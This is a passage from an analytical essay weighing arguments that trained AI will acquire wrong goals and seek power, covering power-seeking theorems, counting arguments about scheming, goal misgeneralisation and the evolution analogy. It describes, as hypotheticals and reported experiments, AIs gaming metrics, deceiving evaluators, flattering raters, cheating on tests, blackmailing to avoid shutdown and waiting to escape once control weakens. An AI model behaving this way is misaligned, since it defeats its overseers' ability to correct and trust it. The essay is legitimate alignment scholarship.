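But the original objection also applies to this repair. As the critic notes, an AI that defends itself against hackers need not defend itself against instructions from legitimate authorities. A bank's security software blocks intruders and still lets the bank's staff switch it off. Attacks and legitimate instructions are not always easy to tell apart, because an attacker might forge an order to shut down, and a well-defended AI would have to doubt some of the orders it received. Anyone defending the argument this way therefore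 has to show that real systems will face attacks of this kind and that learning to resist attackers will also make them resist the people in charge, since neither follows from their being good at long tasks.

### Whether agency generalises

The other repair is an agency-generalisation hypothesis, which the critic suspects is closer to MIRI's thinking. On this hypothesis, a sufficiently smart AI with some signs of goal-directedness will generalise from them and acquire the other characteristics of goal-directed agents described in the instrumental convergence thesis. An AI that learned to chase late deliveries would then also tend to remove threats, even if its work didn't require it.

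If the hypothesis is true, it fills the gap, but the critic would at least want the argument to state it. MIRI comes close to stating it when it says that reliable success at long, complex activities takes "the disposition to readily deploy this machinery on a wide range of tasks", where the machinery is the ability to strategise and adapt. However, an AI could use its planning ability on many tasks without ever using it against the club that hired it.

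The critic also doubts that the hypothesis is true, and describes two ways in which developers might obtain a stadium builder. They could put an AI project manager in charge of AI teams, such as a legal team and a construction team, after each had proved itself on many smaller projects. Each part would then be doing familiar work, even if the whole project was new. Or they could train a single AI by reinforcement learning in a detailed simulation of a city. This AI might misapply what it had learned when used in the real world, though the critic expects the result to be ineffective more often than dangerous. In both cases the training explains all the goal-directed behaviour that the job requires, so we need not suppose that the AI has acquired agency in general.

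A commenter objected that this works only because stadiums are too easy. People already know how to build them and can check the result, so developers can divide up the work or simulate it. For a task that nobody knows how to do, the AIs would have to keep creating other AIs as needed, resulting in a "big multi-AI blob which you don't understand", or developers would have to train an AI in the real world or hope that its training on other tasks carried over. The critic replied that even eliminating disease differs from building a stadium only in degree, and that it requires negotiation, project management, office politics and exceptionally good science, but not eliminating threatening agents.

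The commenter is right that harder tasks take away some of our reasons for confidence. *Without fundamental advances misalignment and catastrophe* predicts that tasks on this scale, scientific projects that would take many people several years, will require robust goal-directed behaviour. Even if that is correct, it only strengthens the inference that a system able to do these tasks is goal-directed. It doesn't strengthen the inference that a goal-directed system will remove threats, although we would be less able to rule that out by inspecting the system's parts.

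The critic saw only weak evidence for the hypothesis in 2025, such as experiments in which models often chose blackmail over being shut down. The critic added that ambitious theoretical arguments about what training will produce have a poor record in machine learning. The critic also considered coding assistants, which sometimes cheat on the tests that check their code. An assistant with a broad desire for its code to pass might also talk users into easier specifications, dissuade them from changing the requirements halfway through, or persuade them to ask for code they do not need. The critic used these systems a lot and had never seen them try to influence users in these ways. One person's experience with the models of 2025 is weak evidence, but the examples help show what broad generalisation would look like.

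How far agency generalises may depend on how much of the world a system can perceive and affect. A commenter on Soares's post remarked that a chess program does nothing if you flip over the board. Another replied that the program's training limits what it can know and come to value, and contrasted it with a model that has learned from all the data humanity can supply and can output any text. If developers applied extreme optimisation pressure to make that model never lose at chess, it might well find strategies that involve acting on the outside world.

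The first commenter answered that developers could simply avoid training the model that way, and that training it to be really good at chess would probably just produce a model that was really good at chess. Others noted that the easiest way never to lose is to refuse to play, and recalled a program that learned to pause Tetris to avoid losing. Nobody wanted that solution, but the program did not try to interfere with the person at the keyboard.

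## Whether most possible goals are harmful

MIRI supports its premise about wrong goals partly by saying that most of the goals an ASI could have would be very bad for us. If so, a defender might not need to know much about a particular AI. Unless somebody had managed to steer it towards a good goal, it would probably have a bad one. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), a LessWrong post that criticises this way of reasoning, gives a version that runs roughly like this:

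1. A superintelligent AI will have some goal out of a vast range of possible goals.
2. Most of those goals would be disastrous for people if such an AI pursued them.
3. *Nothing about the way developers make the AI strongly favours the harmless ones.*
4. So the AI's goal will probably be disastrous.

Line 2 is easy to believe. Few of the things an AI might try to maximise, from server racks to known prime numbers, require anybody to be alive. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents* (2024) makes a similar point about a more relevant group of goals, those useful enough for somebody to want in an AI. Among these, it seems easy to find goals that would be as bad as extinction and hard to find any that would not. An AI that cared only about a company's revenue might be worth a lot to that company for a while, even if it obeyed only the laws that were too expensive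 to break. AI Impacts considers the whole argument suggestive but not conclusive.

Line 3 doesn't follow from the lines above it. Most possible chemicals would not cure malaria, and many would poison the patient, but this poses little danger if a health ministry's supplier can make the right drug. Likewise, if developers can choose an AI's goal, it hardly matters how many bad goals they could have chosen.

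### What "most" means

As with plans, "most goals" has no definite meaning until each goal has a weight. Mathematicians call such an assignment of weights a measure.

*Counting arguments in AI safety* argues that "random goal" is underspecified in the same way as "random chord" in Bertrand's paradox. The paradox concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle (a straight line joining two points on it) is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if you pick the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if you pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if you pick a random point inside the circle as the chord's midpoint. Each method treats its own options as equally likely, and the word "random" doesn't specify which method to use.

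One commenter replied that almost any measure would give friendly goals a tiny share, unless someone deliberately built in a preference for them. The post's author called this "a counting argument about counting arguments", since it counts measures instead of goals and so needs weights for the measures. That objection is fair, but it is still hard to think of a natural measure that ignores what people want and yet makes benevolent goals common. However, developers know something about what people want, so a measure that ignores it may be a poor guide to the AIs they build.

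### Turner's theorems

The best-known attempt to make the counting precise is *Optimal policies tend to seek power* (2021), by Turner and four colleagues. They model an AI's situation as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another and a reward function that gives each state a number. They assume that the AI always follows the optimal policy, the one that brings the most reward over time. Then they ask which actions would be optimal for most reward functions.

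They define "most" by taking any reward function, reassigning its numbers to the states in every possible way, and counting how many of the resulting functions favour each action. Suppose an AI must end up permanently switched off, working in a library, or working in a laboratory. It cares only about where it ends up, and the rewards are 0, 5 and 10. Being switched off gets the 10 in two of the six possible assignments, so the AI avoids being switched off in the other four. If there were 99 places to work and one best reward, it would avoid being switched off in 99% of the assignments.

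Turner and his colleagues prove something similar for much more complicated environments. Their definition of power, as Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, presents it, is:

> Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward the AI could collect from state *s* onwards, *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the AI cares about the future. The formula averages over the reward functions the AI might have. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves only the reward the AI can still affect, and the fraction at the front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Roughly, a state gives an AI power if it is a good starting point for many different goals.

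According to one theorem, if a state offers all the options of another state, allowing for relabelling, and perhaps more, it gives the AI at least as much power under most shuffles. Another theorem covers actions that lead to separate regions the AI could not otherwise reach. If one region contains a copy of the other's options, going there is optimal at least as often. These models usually represent being switched off as a single state that the AI can never leave, so avoiding it is optimal for most reward functions.

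Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimal behaviour in *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power* (2022). Their result covers any decision-maker whose choices change in a suitably symmetrical way when its settings change. In the small example, suppose that whenever a setting makes the AI choose to be switched off, one swap of labels in that setting would make it choose the library and another would make it choose the laboratory. Each setting that makes the AI choose to be switched off then has two counterparts that keep it running, so the settings that keep it running outnumber the others by at least two to one. This holds even if the AI plans badly or stops at the first acceptable option.

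The AIs this covers include ones that developers can easily redirect, as we would want with a controllable AI. Even if most of the available settings lead to power-seeking, the developers might never use one of them. Turner and Tadepalli also speculate that different reward functions would train different internal goals into an advanced AI, so most reward functions would produce AIs that tend to seek power. Even if this is correct, it concerns most possible reward functions, not the ones that companies use.

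### From the theorems to catastrophe

Thorstad denies that the theorems show AIs would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity. An AI that avoids being switched off has not thereby taken anything from anyone. Turner and his colleagues conjecture that AIs that care about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but they offer little support for this. "Power" in their sense means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, and an AI could be well placed to help a hospital without weakening its staff.

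Thorstad also objects that shuffling the rewards ignores the people who design AIs. Suppose someone can help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. If we shuffle the true moral values of these acts, most of the results will favour something other than helping. But this gives no reason to expect a reasonably decent person to mug her. Thorstad says that anyone who expects an AI to behave worse must argue that it will lack moral understanding or motivation. Defenders such as Häggström do argue that it will lack moral motivation, but they do not derive this from the theorems.

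His cleverest objection is about how the theorems count states. He replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the AI does things like count sheep and from which it can never return. If the library and the laboratory are the only alternatives and Dreamland has 198 states, the best reward falls in Dreamland in 99% of the shuffles. By the same reasoning as before, most AIs would go there and stay. A defender could accept this, but then developers could deal with the threat by teaching their AIs about Dreamland. Or the defender could say that a sophisticated AI would see that the dream states are much alike and value them as one. That is plausible, but it is a claim about what the AI values, and counting states does not support it. As with Bertrand's chords, the answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities.

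An earlier model, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2015), has a similar gap. They divide the universe into regions, and their AI adds up the value it places on each. It will strip a region it does not care about if it can use the resources better elsewhere. It will do the same to a region it does care about if the gain is greater than the most it could lose there. Thorstad finds this unsurprising and compares it to grinding coffee beans, which he does every morning because he cares little about them. But how much the AI values the region where people live is an input to the model, and if developers set that value high, the AI will move resources into the region, not out of it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that the AI would then rearrange the region to suit its own preferences, and that human preferences are too complicated for the AI's to match by chance. This is a serious worry, but as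 Thorstad points out, their theorems do not establish it.

### Gallow's random desires

The philosopher Gallow concedes more to defenders in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He grants that the desires of a superintelligent AI, which he calls Sia, are chosen at random, and works out what it would probably do.

In his model, each way the world could turn out satisfies Sia's desires to some degree, expressed as a number. We expect the same number for every world, we think it equally likely to be above or below that value by any given amount, and learning the number for some worlds tells us nothing about the others. Sia then chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of these numbers weighted by how likely each world is if she performs the act. Gallow proves that for any two acts, random desires are equally likely to favour either one. With three or more acts, some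 can still be likelier than others to come out on top, and he finds three tendencies of this kind:

- **Leaving less to chance.** An act that might lead to many different worlds has an expected utility close to the middle, because good and bad outcomes average out. An act with a predictable result is more often the best option, and also more often the worst. In one of his illustrations, the chances of Sia choosing each of three acts are 38%, 33% and 29%.
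- **Keeping her desires.** Suppose Sia can keep her present desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new ones that will make her choose *a*. Keeping them gives her the better of two outcomes, while changing them gives her only one. If all three outcomes are equally likely to be the best, she keeps her desires two times out of three.
- **Having more choices later.** If Sia can take today's prize or wait for one of four others, and each is equally likely to be her favourite, she waits four times out of five.

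Self-preservation, resources and better technology are not on this list. Gallow uses a game of Russian roulette to show that a tendency to keep choices open is different from a tendency to stay alive. In each round, Sia can stop and be sure to survive, or take a one-in-six risk of death and, if she lives, face the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so if her desires are random, she is much more likely to play the first round than to stop.

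Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". A person asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either. Sia might similarly be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, and still be unlikely to do it. It is also unclear whether his three tendencies make killing everyone more or less likely. Killing everyone might leave less to chance, or it might leave more, because people would fight back. He concludes that the tendencies give at best weak support to the idea that catastrophe is the default.

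Even the tendency to keep one's goals is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals.

But Gallow's results depend heavily on his choice of measure. Because the numbers for different worlds are independent, we can't infer from Sia's love of a world with a million paperclips whether she would like one with a million and one. Goals such as "as many paperclips as possible" therefore get almost no weight, and these are the goals that Bostrom and Omohundro usually have in mind. If we instead picked a random object and gave Sia the goal of making as many of it as she could, more resources would help her nearly every time. Neither method describes how anyone builds an AI, but the comparison shows that an AI's interest in resources depends on the kind of goal it has.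 A defender of the argument therefore needs evidence that training produces goals that call for as much of something as possible.

### The overfitting objection

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning leads to false predictions about existing neural networks. They are responding to an argument about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims so that it can pursue its own later. According to this argument, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out in a report, an AI with almost any long-term goal could scheme and earn high reward in training, while an AI that does not scheme needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward. In this sense there are "more" schemers, so we should expect training to produce one.

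Belrose and Pope construct a parallel argument about overfitting, in which a neural network fits its training examples but does badly on new ones. A network that does well on new examples must handle them in a fairly specific way, whereas one that overfits can do almost anything with them. By this reasoning, there are "more" networks that overfit, so we should expect training to produce one of those. Their example is a network that learned to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible problems, each with 19,999 possible answers, and the network trained on just 992 of the problems. Among all the sets of answers that get those 992 right, the share that also gets at least half of the remaining problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to calculate, yet the network learned to solve problems it had not seen.

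Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to be nearly perfect on their training examples but no better than chance on new ones. The internal numbers of these networks were often similar to those of networks that did well on new examples. Ordinary training instead produced networks with 98.5% accuracy on new examples. Belrose and Pope infer that we cannot tell what training will produce by counting the alternatives, and they put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

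Carlsmith told them that he was more persuaded by a looser argument: there seem to be lots of ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless something about training rules it out. They reply that there also seem to be lots of ways to overfit. This reply weakens his argument, but an estimate as low as 0.1% also needs positive evidence about training. They briefly offer some, such as the tendency of networks to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little.

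Several commenters replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted combinations of a network's internal settings rather than behaviours. Training adjusts these settings, and many combinations can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a network has 100 on-off settings. A general rule for addition fixes 40 and leaves 60 free, so 2<sup>60</sup> combinations implement it. Memorising the training answers fixes 90 and leaves 10 free, so only 2<sup>10</sup> combinations do that, including all the different ways they might answer new problems. The general rule is then about a quadrillion times as common, so by this count we should expect the network to learn to add.

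This defends counting against the parody, but the conclusion now depends mostly on the weight given to simple rules. A critic in the thread asked what counting added once the options had such different weights. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, yet we can be confident that the bias is close to 60%. Someone replied that weighting each option by its probability is still counting, and that by every reasonable measure most goals differ from human values.

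Another commenter argued that simplicity favours bad goals, because an instruction that begins "the goal is" and continues with random bits is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness. This assumes that an AI has something like a slot for its goal, separate from the rest of its machinery. Belrose and Pope think this unlikely, because training a whole network for a task usually works better than building one from reusable parts. On their view, an AI learns patterns of behaviour, and its goals are our way of describing those patterns. If they are right, we should count behaviours rather than goals, and evidence about how networks behave on new examples becomes more relevant.

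The best reply counts only goals that are compatible with training. When a network learns the wrong rule for addition, its mistake shows up on new problems. But an AI that understood it was in training, and wanted to keep its goal, would give the right answers whether it wanted paperclips or prime numbers. It would do equally well on new test problems, so we could not infer its goal from a good score. A vast number of goals would therefore be compatible with training, and the success of ordinary networks on new examples would offer little reassurance about which one the AI had.

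This reply identifies a real difference between scheming and overfitting, but it starts with an AI that already has a goal and can deceive people. How training shapes an AI's goals before that point could greatly affect which goal it ends up with, and two goals that are both compatible with training need not be equally likely. The commenter who gave this reply accepted that if scheming were ruled out for other reasons, counting would provide negligible evidence of doom.

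### Programs are not written at random

Most possible computer programs crash. Code produced by hitting keys at random would almost certainly fail to run, and a book produced that way would be gibberish. Yet we don't expect the next book we open to be gibberish, because people write books on purpose. Programmers also run their code and fix what goes wrong. To predict that a particular program will crash, we need to know something about how hard it was to write and how well its programmers tested it.

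Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares counting arguments to the creationist argument that evolution could not have found working proteins because very few possible proteins work. Like AI training, evolution does not sample at random from everything possible. *Counting arguments in AI safety* adds the example of legs. Hardly any of the possible DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse would also produce legs, but legs are common among intelligent animals because they were useful and natural selection favoured them. According to the same piece, we do not know how hard it would be to set up a process that favours AIs that won't kill us.

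Defenders can answer that debugging works for ordinary programs because a crash is easy to notice and usually does little harm. An AI with a bad goal might appear to work perfectly, and if it were powerful enough to take over, its developers might not get a second attempt. Critics expect weaker AIs to fail first, which would give developers practice. The two sides disagree about how well developers can find and correct mistakes, and the number of possible goals does not help resolve that.

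Counting gives us reason to think that few possible goals are good, so it would be reckless for developers to leave an AI's goal to luck. But it doesn't show how often developers who try to give an AI a good goal will succeed. The commenter who defended counting under *Counting arguments in AI safety* illustrated this with some made-up numbers. A superintelligent network with random settings might have one chance in 10<sup>9999</sup> of being friendly. If developers started from a network trained to predict text, the chance might be around 20%, and further training might raise it to around 50%. Almost all of that increase comes from the commenter's beliefs about training.

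## Whether training leaves an AI with the wrong goals

Anyone arguing that an AI's goal will probably be wrong has to look at how developers train the AI, because they don't pick its goal at random. The usual argument starts from the fact that developers cannot write a goal into a neural network. They can only run the network, score what it does, and adjust its internal settings so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Goals that would lead to the same behaviour, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's example of painting a barn, earn the same score, so even a perfect score doesn't show which of them the AI has.

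### Two goals with the same score

Suppose a health ministry trains an AI to choose malaria measures in a simulated country. The AI picks one measure for each district, and its score depends on how few cases the clinics then report. The simulated clinics always report accurately. After training, the ministry puts the AI in charge of the real programme, where it can also change the rules about which cases clinics must report. In one district, 1,000 people will catch malaria if nobody does anything:

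| Measure | People who fall ill | Cases that clinics report | Available in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | 400 | 400 | Yes |
| Spraying houses | 600 | 600 | Yes |
| Narrower reporting rules | 1,000 | 50 | No |

In the simulation, an AI that wants fewer people to fall ill and an AI that wants fewer reported cases will both choose bed nets. In the real district, the first will choose bed nets again, but the second will narrow the reporting rules. More training in the same simulation would not help, because the two AIs would make the same choice there every time.

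The ministry could add false reporting to the simulation and penalize it. That would deal with this trick, but only because somebody had thought of it. The penalty might also leave the AI's goal of low figures as strong as before, and teach it to avoid only the penalized tricks.

The writer Benjamin Todd gives an example of a problem that is harder to fix. One AI always tells the truth, a second tells the truth when it might get caught lying, and a third tells people what they want to hear. Training could reward all three equally. Developers can reward honesty only where they can check it, and in those cases the second AI also has reason to be honest. Surprise checks would distinguish the first two AIs, as long as the second could not recognise a check.

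Researchers' predictions about AI motives face the same difficulty. Some expect powerful AIs to pursue reward itself, some expect a patchwork of habits that apply in different contexts, and others expect an almost arbitrary long-term goal. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that the same justification supports all of these predictions, because an AI with any of these motives would do well in training. A high score is therefore poor evidence for one motive over the others. Which motive the AI has still matters a great deal, because nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to "radically different outcomes in deployment", as the follow-up post *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* puts it.

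So far, this shows only that a trained AI *may* have the wrong goal. The ministry's AI may well want what the ministry wants.

### Gillen and Barnett's argument from new knowledge

Gillen and Peter Barnett (2024) try to get from "may" to "probably" in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes of training powerful AI*. In a later review of the piece, Gillen remarked that few posts had tried to explain why failures of this kind are likely rather than just possible. Their argument runs roughly as follows, with italics again marking the step that brings in wrong goals:

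1. People will want AIs to do new science on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer.
2. Nobody can list the necessary steps in advance, so an AI able to do such work must choose its actions by whether they lead to the desired outcome.
3. The AI will have to learn new facts and skills as it works, and largely decide for itself what to learn.
4. *Feedback on behaviour leaves much about an AI's goals unsettled, and its new knowledge and circumstances will expose differences that training never tested.*
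5. So the AI will probably pursue goals that its developers did not intend.

Step 2 resembles Soares's claim about long tasks, though Gillen and Peter Barnett allow that such an AI might also obey constraints, such as a rule against killing. Step 3 goes beyond Soares's claim. During the Manhattan Project, scientists had to invent Monte Carlo methods, which use random samples to estimate integrals too complicated to work out directly. Hodgkin and Huxley could measure the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane because somebody had noticed that some squid have extremely large nerve fibres. An AI doing comparable work could not have everything it needed when its training ended. A person could direct its learning, but would need to understand both the problem and the gaps in the AI's abilities, which would slow the research to roughly human speed.

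The AI that finishes the project will therefore differ from the one its developers tested. Gillen and Peter Barnett describe several ways this could matter. Suppose developers train an AI to solve puzzles and punish it for hacking the program that checks its solutions. Training might give it an aversion to cheating or the false belief that hacking never works. The AI stops cheating in both cases, but the false belief will last only until it learns more about computers.

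Or suppose developers train an AI to make money and punish it when it steals. It might come to want only honest profits, or it might want profits of any kind and have a separate mechanism that blocks actions resembling theft. In the second case, it could later get around the mechanism by paying somebody else to break the law. Gillen and Peter Barnett compare the mechanism to a fear of heights, which people try to overcome when it gets in the way of something they want.

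Sometimes more thinking exposes the difference without any new facts. A chess program like AlphaZero guides its search with trained estimates of which moves are promising. If developers train those estimates to favour moves that keep the bishops far apart, the program will usually keep them apart. But if it searches more deeply, it will find winning moves that bring the bishops together, and the search can override the preference.

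Training can also lead an AI to value something for its own sake because it was useful for reaching other goals. For example, an AI that runs a factory does better if it has influence over the employees, so training might lead it to value influence partly for its own sake. This would hardly matter in the factory, but it could matter a lot if the AI had a chance to gain much more power.

Gillen and Peter Barnett add other possible failures, including deliberate deception and mistakes in the scoring, and say that only one has to happen for the AI to be misaligned. This is true, but it doesn't establish how likely misalignment is. If there were five independent failures, each with a 10% chance, at least one would happen about 41% of the time. If each had a 50% chance, that would rise to about 97%. Their examples make the failures easy to imagine but don't show which figure is closer to the truth.

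Some of the failures might also be harmless. Gillen and Peter Barnett discuss an AI whose goals shift as it reads new text, and they think it would most likely just stop working properly on a long task. Their main text defines misalignment as having goals or constraints that differ from the intended ones, but their glossary adds that the difference must be large enough to lead to bad outcomes. The examples support the looser definition much better than the stricter one.

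### Whether good behaviour carries over

Gillen and Peter Barnett expect competence to generalise. They argue that an AI that has overcome a hundred obstacles can probably overcome another of roughly the same kind. A critic can fairly ask why an AI that has followed instructions on a hundred kinds of task would not also follow them on the next.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that good behavior learned in training might carry over to real use. Researchers have trained models to follow instructions in a narrow area, such as answering questions in English, and found that the models then followed instructions in other languages and on programming tasks. The reply also suggests a way to avoid a large jump from training to real use. Developers would train an AI on research tasks that take a human expert a year, then ask it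 to build a slightly more capable AI that can be trusted with two-year tasks. That AI would build the next, and so on. Each AI would work on tasks similar to those in its training, and none would have to align a successor vastly smarter than itself.

A commenter objected that this plan assumes the problem is already solved, since the first AI must be trustworthy. People can automatically check whether an AI has tampered with the tests for its code, but it is much harder to check whether a proposed change to an AI will make it more obedient or help it escape oversight. The commenter recalled an early experiment in which a simulated hand learned to look as if it was holding a ball, because that was easier than holding one and the human graders could not tell the difference.

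The reply is correct that a one-year research task is a far smaller thing to get right than the behaviour of a superintelligence. But the plan works only if people can judge alignment research well enough to reward good work rather than work that looks good. If they can't, the AI designing its own successor may want its research to look good, much as the other AI wants low malaria figures.

### When the wrong goal scores higher

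In the ministry's simulation, the intended goal and the wrong goal score equally well. Todd, writing more recently than Gillen and Peter Barnett, is also concerned about cases where the wrong goal scores higher. He writes that developers cannot reward the motives they want, "only behaviour that looks good to us". If human raters prefer flattery to honest criticism, an AI that flatters them will score higher than an honest one. If developers train an AI to make money within the law, but it can make more by secretly breaking the law, training will favour an AI that does so.

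This argument is stronger than the one from ties because it gives a reason to expect a particular wrong goal. A developer who notices that raters reward flattery can try to fix this by giving them better instructions or checking their ratings against the facts. Todd expects this to become harder as AIs get better at finding flaws that their developers have missed.

Todd also describes the King Lear problem, named after the king whose daughters flattered him until he gave them his kingdom. An AI has no reason to attempt an escape that will certainly fail, so it might follow orders while people can stop it and change its behaviour once escape becomes easy. The new circumstance here is the AI's power rather than its knowledge.

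Todd adds a version of Omohundro's argument about self-preservation, but he is much less certain of catastrophe than MIRI. He puts the risk at between 5% and 50%, depending on how pessimistic he feels.

### The comparison with evolution

MIRI cites human evolution as evidence that training produces unintended goals. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, including copies in relatives, a measure of success biologists call inclusive genetic fitness. But humans came to want things that usually went with fitness, such as sex and sweet or fatty food, rather than fitness itself. Birth control and junk food later let people satisfy those wants without the benefit to their genes. MIRI concludes that even a simple and exact training target need not become the goal of the mind that training produces.

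The comparison with human evolution is good evidence that this *can* happen. Like the AI that wants low malaria figures, humans behaved as their training favoured until they had a new option. Whether the comparison is also evidence of what will usually happen depends on how closely AI training resembles evolution.

Carlsmith argues that natural selection could not have given our ancestors a desire for inclusive genetic fitness, because humans had no concept of it until quite recently. A language model, by contrast, first learns from a vast amount of human writing, and it needs to understand honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness very early. When developers later reward honest answers, the model already has a concept of honesty that could become part of its motives.

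This difference is real and makes completely alien goals less likely, but it is less useful for separating the intended goal from similar ones. A model trained on so much human writing also has concepts of flattery, passing an inspection, and saying what the boss wants to hear. "Malaria cases" and "reported malaria cases" are both ordinary human ideas. Carlsmith thinks it quite plausible that AIs' motives will be strange, though he doubts that this would be as disastrous as Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

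In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) describe another difference between evolution and AI training. Natural selection acts on the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the procedure used to train neural networks, adjusts all of a network's parameters. The three authors think gradient descent has more in common with learning in a human brain than with evolution. A child raised in a culture that considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably come to agree, they say, so in this case training does produce the values it was meant to.

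Gradient descent can shape a network much more finely than natural selection can shape a brain, but it changes the network's settings only to improve the training score. If two goals produce the same behaviour on every training example, they get the same score, so the score can't favour one over the other, however many settings gradient descent can adjust. Other features of training, such as a tendency to learn simple rules, might favour the intended goal, but that needs a separate argument.

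Matthew Barnett and his colleagues also reply that the same doubt could apply to anybody. A co-worker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be generous, or might be planning to poison everyone. Many motives fit the behaviour, but without specific evidence of a plot we reasonably assume generosity. The example shows that several explanations can fit the same facts without being equally likely. However, we trust the co-worker partly because we know a great deal about people and how rarely they poison each other. We have much less experience of AIs, and none of AIs that could take over.

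How well human goals match what evolution selected for is open to dispute. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* observes that most people still want children, and many want children who are genetically their own. So something close to fitness did become a human goal. But plenty of people who could afford a very large family choose to have one or two children, which is a poor way to spread their genes. Evolution produced a partial match, and it is only one case, so we cannot infer from it how often training will miss its target.

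### Knowing what people want and caring about it

Carlsmith grants that an AI can understand honesty without wanting to be honest, the distinction Dung drew about ethics. MIRI's 2017 research agenda illustrated this distinction with people who learn what natural selection "intended" sex for and "do not suddenly decide that contraceptives are abhorrent". The malaria AI that wants low figures might know that the ministry cares about sick people. It would need to know this to hide what it was doing.

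Defenders also argue that knowledge should come more easily than good motives because experience corrects false beliefs. An AI that misunderstands how mosquitoes breed will do badly at controlling them, and whatever improves its reasoning about mosquitoes will probably help it with other subjects. But an AI with the wrong goals need not do badly at pursuing them.

Critics answer that developers can provide the missing correction. Training adjusts a network according to its score, and developers can penalise a cruel answer as strongly as a false one, in finer detail as the AI improves. This works when a wrong goal leads to behaviour that developers see and recognise as wrong, but not when the goal has yet to affect behaviour. After training stops, the AI will keep discovering its factual mistakes, but there may be nothing to correct its goals. This gives Gillen and Peter Barnett a fair reason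 to expect skills to carry over to new situations more reliably than goals, though not to expect goals to fail every time.

The distinction was at the centre of a heated dispute in 2023. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett argued that the language model GPT-4 should make MIRI more optimistic. Many readers thought he was accusing MIRI of having predicted that AIs would never understand human values, and he was not. He separated three problems:

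- getting an AI to understand what people value;
- getting an explicit, usable function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does;
- getting an AI to care about what that function recommends.

An AI might solve the first of these problems for itself and be no help with the second, since it could lie or stay silent when people asked for its judgement. But GPT-4 answered moral questions sensibly and openly, and usually did what its users meant. Matthew Barnett took this as evidence that the second problem was easier than MIRI had suggested. In a 2017 talk, for example, Soares had called the story of Mickey Mouse and the enchanted broom a "pretty realistic" fictional portrayal of AI. The broom floods the room because Mickey's instruction to fill a cauldron leaves out other things he cares about.

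Defenders replied that the third problem had always been the main one, and that a judge of everyday dilemmas was not what they had meant by the second. They argued that the goal would have to remain good even when a superintelligence searched for outcomes far outside ordinary experience, because it might find some that the judge rated highly but people would hate.

A year later, Matthew Barnett restated his point more simply. Around 2015, he wrote, many people on LessWrong had expected developers to give an AI a specific goal, which it would follow rigidly to a disastrous extreme. Language models generally follow instructions in the way their users intend. One reviewer thought the post was extremely important but that its confrontational tone had made the discussion unproductive. Another agreed that opinion had changed, and criticised defenders for attacking claims Barnett had not made.

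Much of this dispute is about who predicted what. It matters to the misalignment premise mainly because it narrows down where the error could come from. If Matthew Barnett is right, developers are less likely to fail because they can't express what they want in a form a machine can use. They could even use one model's moral judgement to score another's behaviour. But Barnett explicitly does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, and a better score still measures only behaviour, so the problem of ties remains.

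### What "by default" means

Both sides say their prediction will come true by default. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares expects that the outcomes a powerful AI cares about will, by default, "not include anything good". In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, agarriga thinks AIs are already coming to do what their users intend. Both are predicting what will happen if developers keep using roughly their current methods. They disagree about how well those methods work, and the phrase "by default" doesn't settle that.

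The phrase has other uses that are easy to confuse with this one. It could mean "if nobody tried to give the AI good goals". Misalignment would be quite likely in that case, but the large AI companies do try. MIRI also calls extinction the "default outcome" if governments do not intervene, which is a prediction about politics as well as training.

In the argument about training, the claim that AIs will be misaligned by default combines two premises:

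> If developers have no reliable method of setting a very capable AI's goals, its goals will probably be wrong. Developers have no such method.

The first premise, that training leaves an AI with the wrong goals, does not follow from the lack of a reliable way to give it the right ones. A method that gave an AI the intended goals seven times out of ten would be far too unreliable for a machine that might take over the world, but it would still usually work. Todd's observation that we "can't be sure" what an AI has learned therefore supports a substantial chance of misalignment, which is enough to call the AI dangerous if the wrong goals would be harmful. To support MIRI's much more confident prediction, defenders need further evidence that today's methods usually fail, as Gillen and Peter Barnett try to show with their examples.

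The second premise describes the current state of alignment research, so further research could make it false. Gillen and Peter Barnett say that building an aligned powerful AI is possible but unlikely with current methods, and that many of the problems would be easier to solve if people could fully read an AI's thoughts. Matthew Barnett and colleagues doubt that a breakthrough is necessary. They write that developers made language models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, noticing problems and fixing them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this stops working once an AI is powerful enough to resist correction. Both views depend on whether people can find and correct a wrong goal in time.

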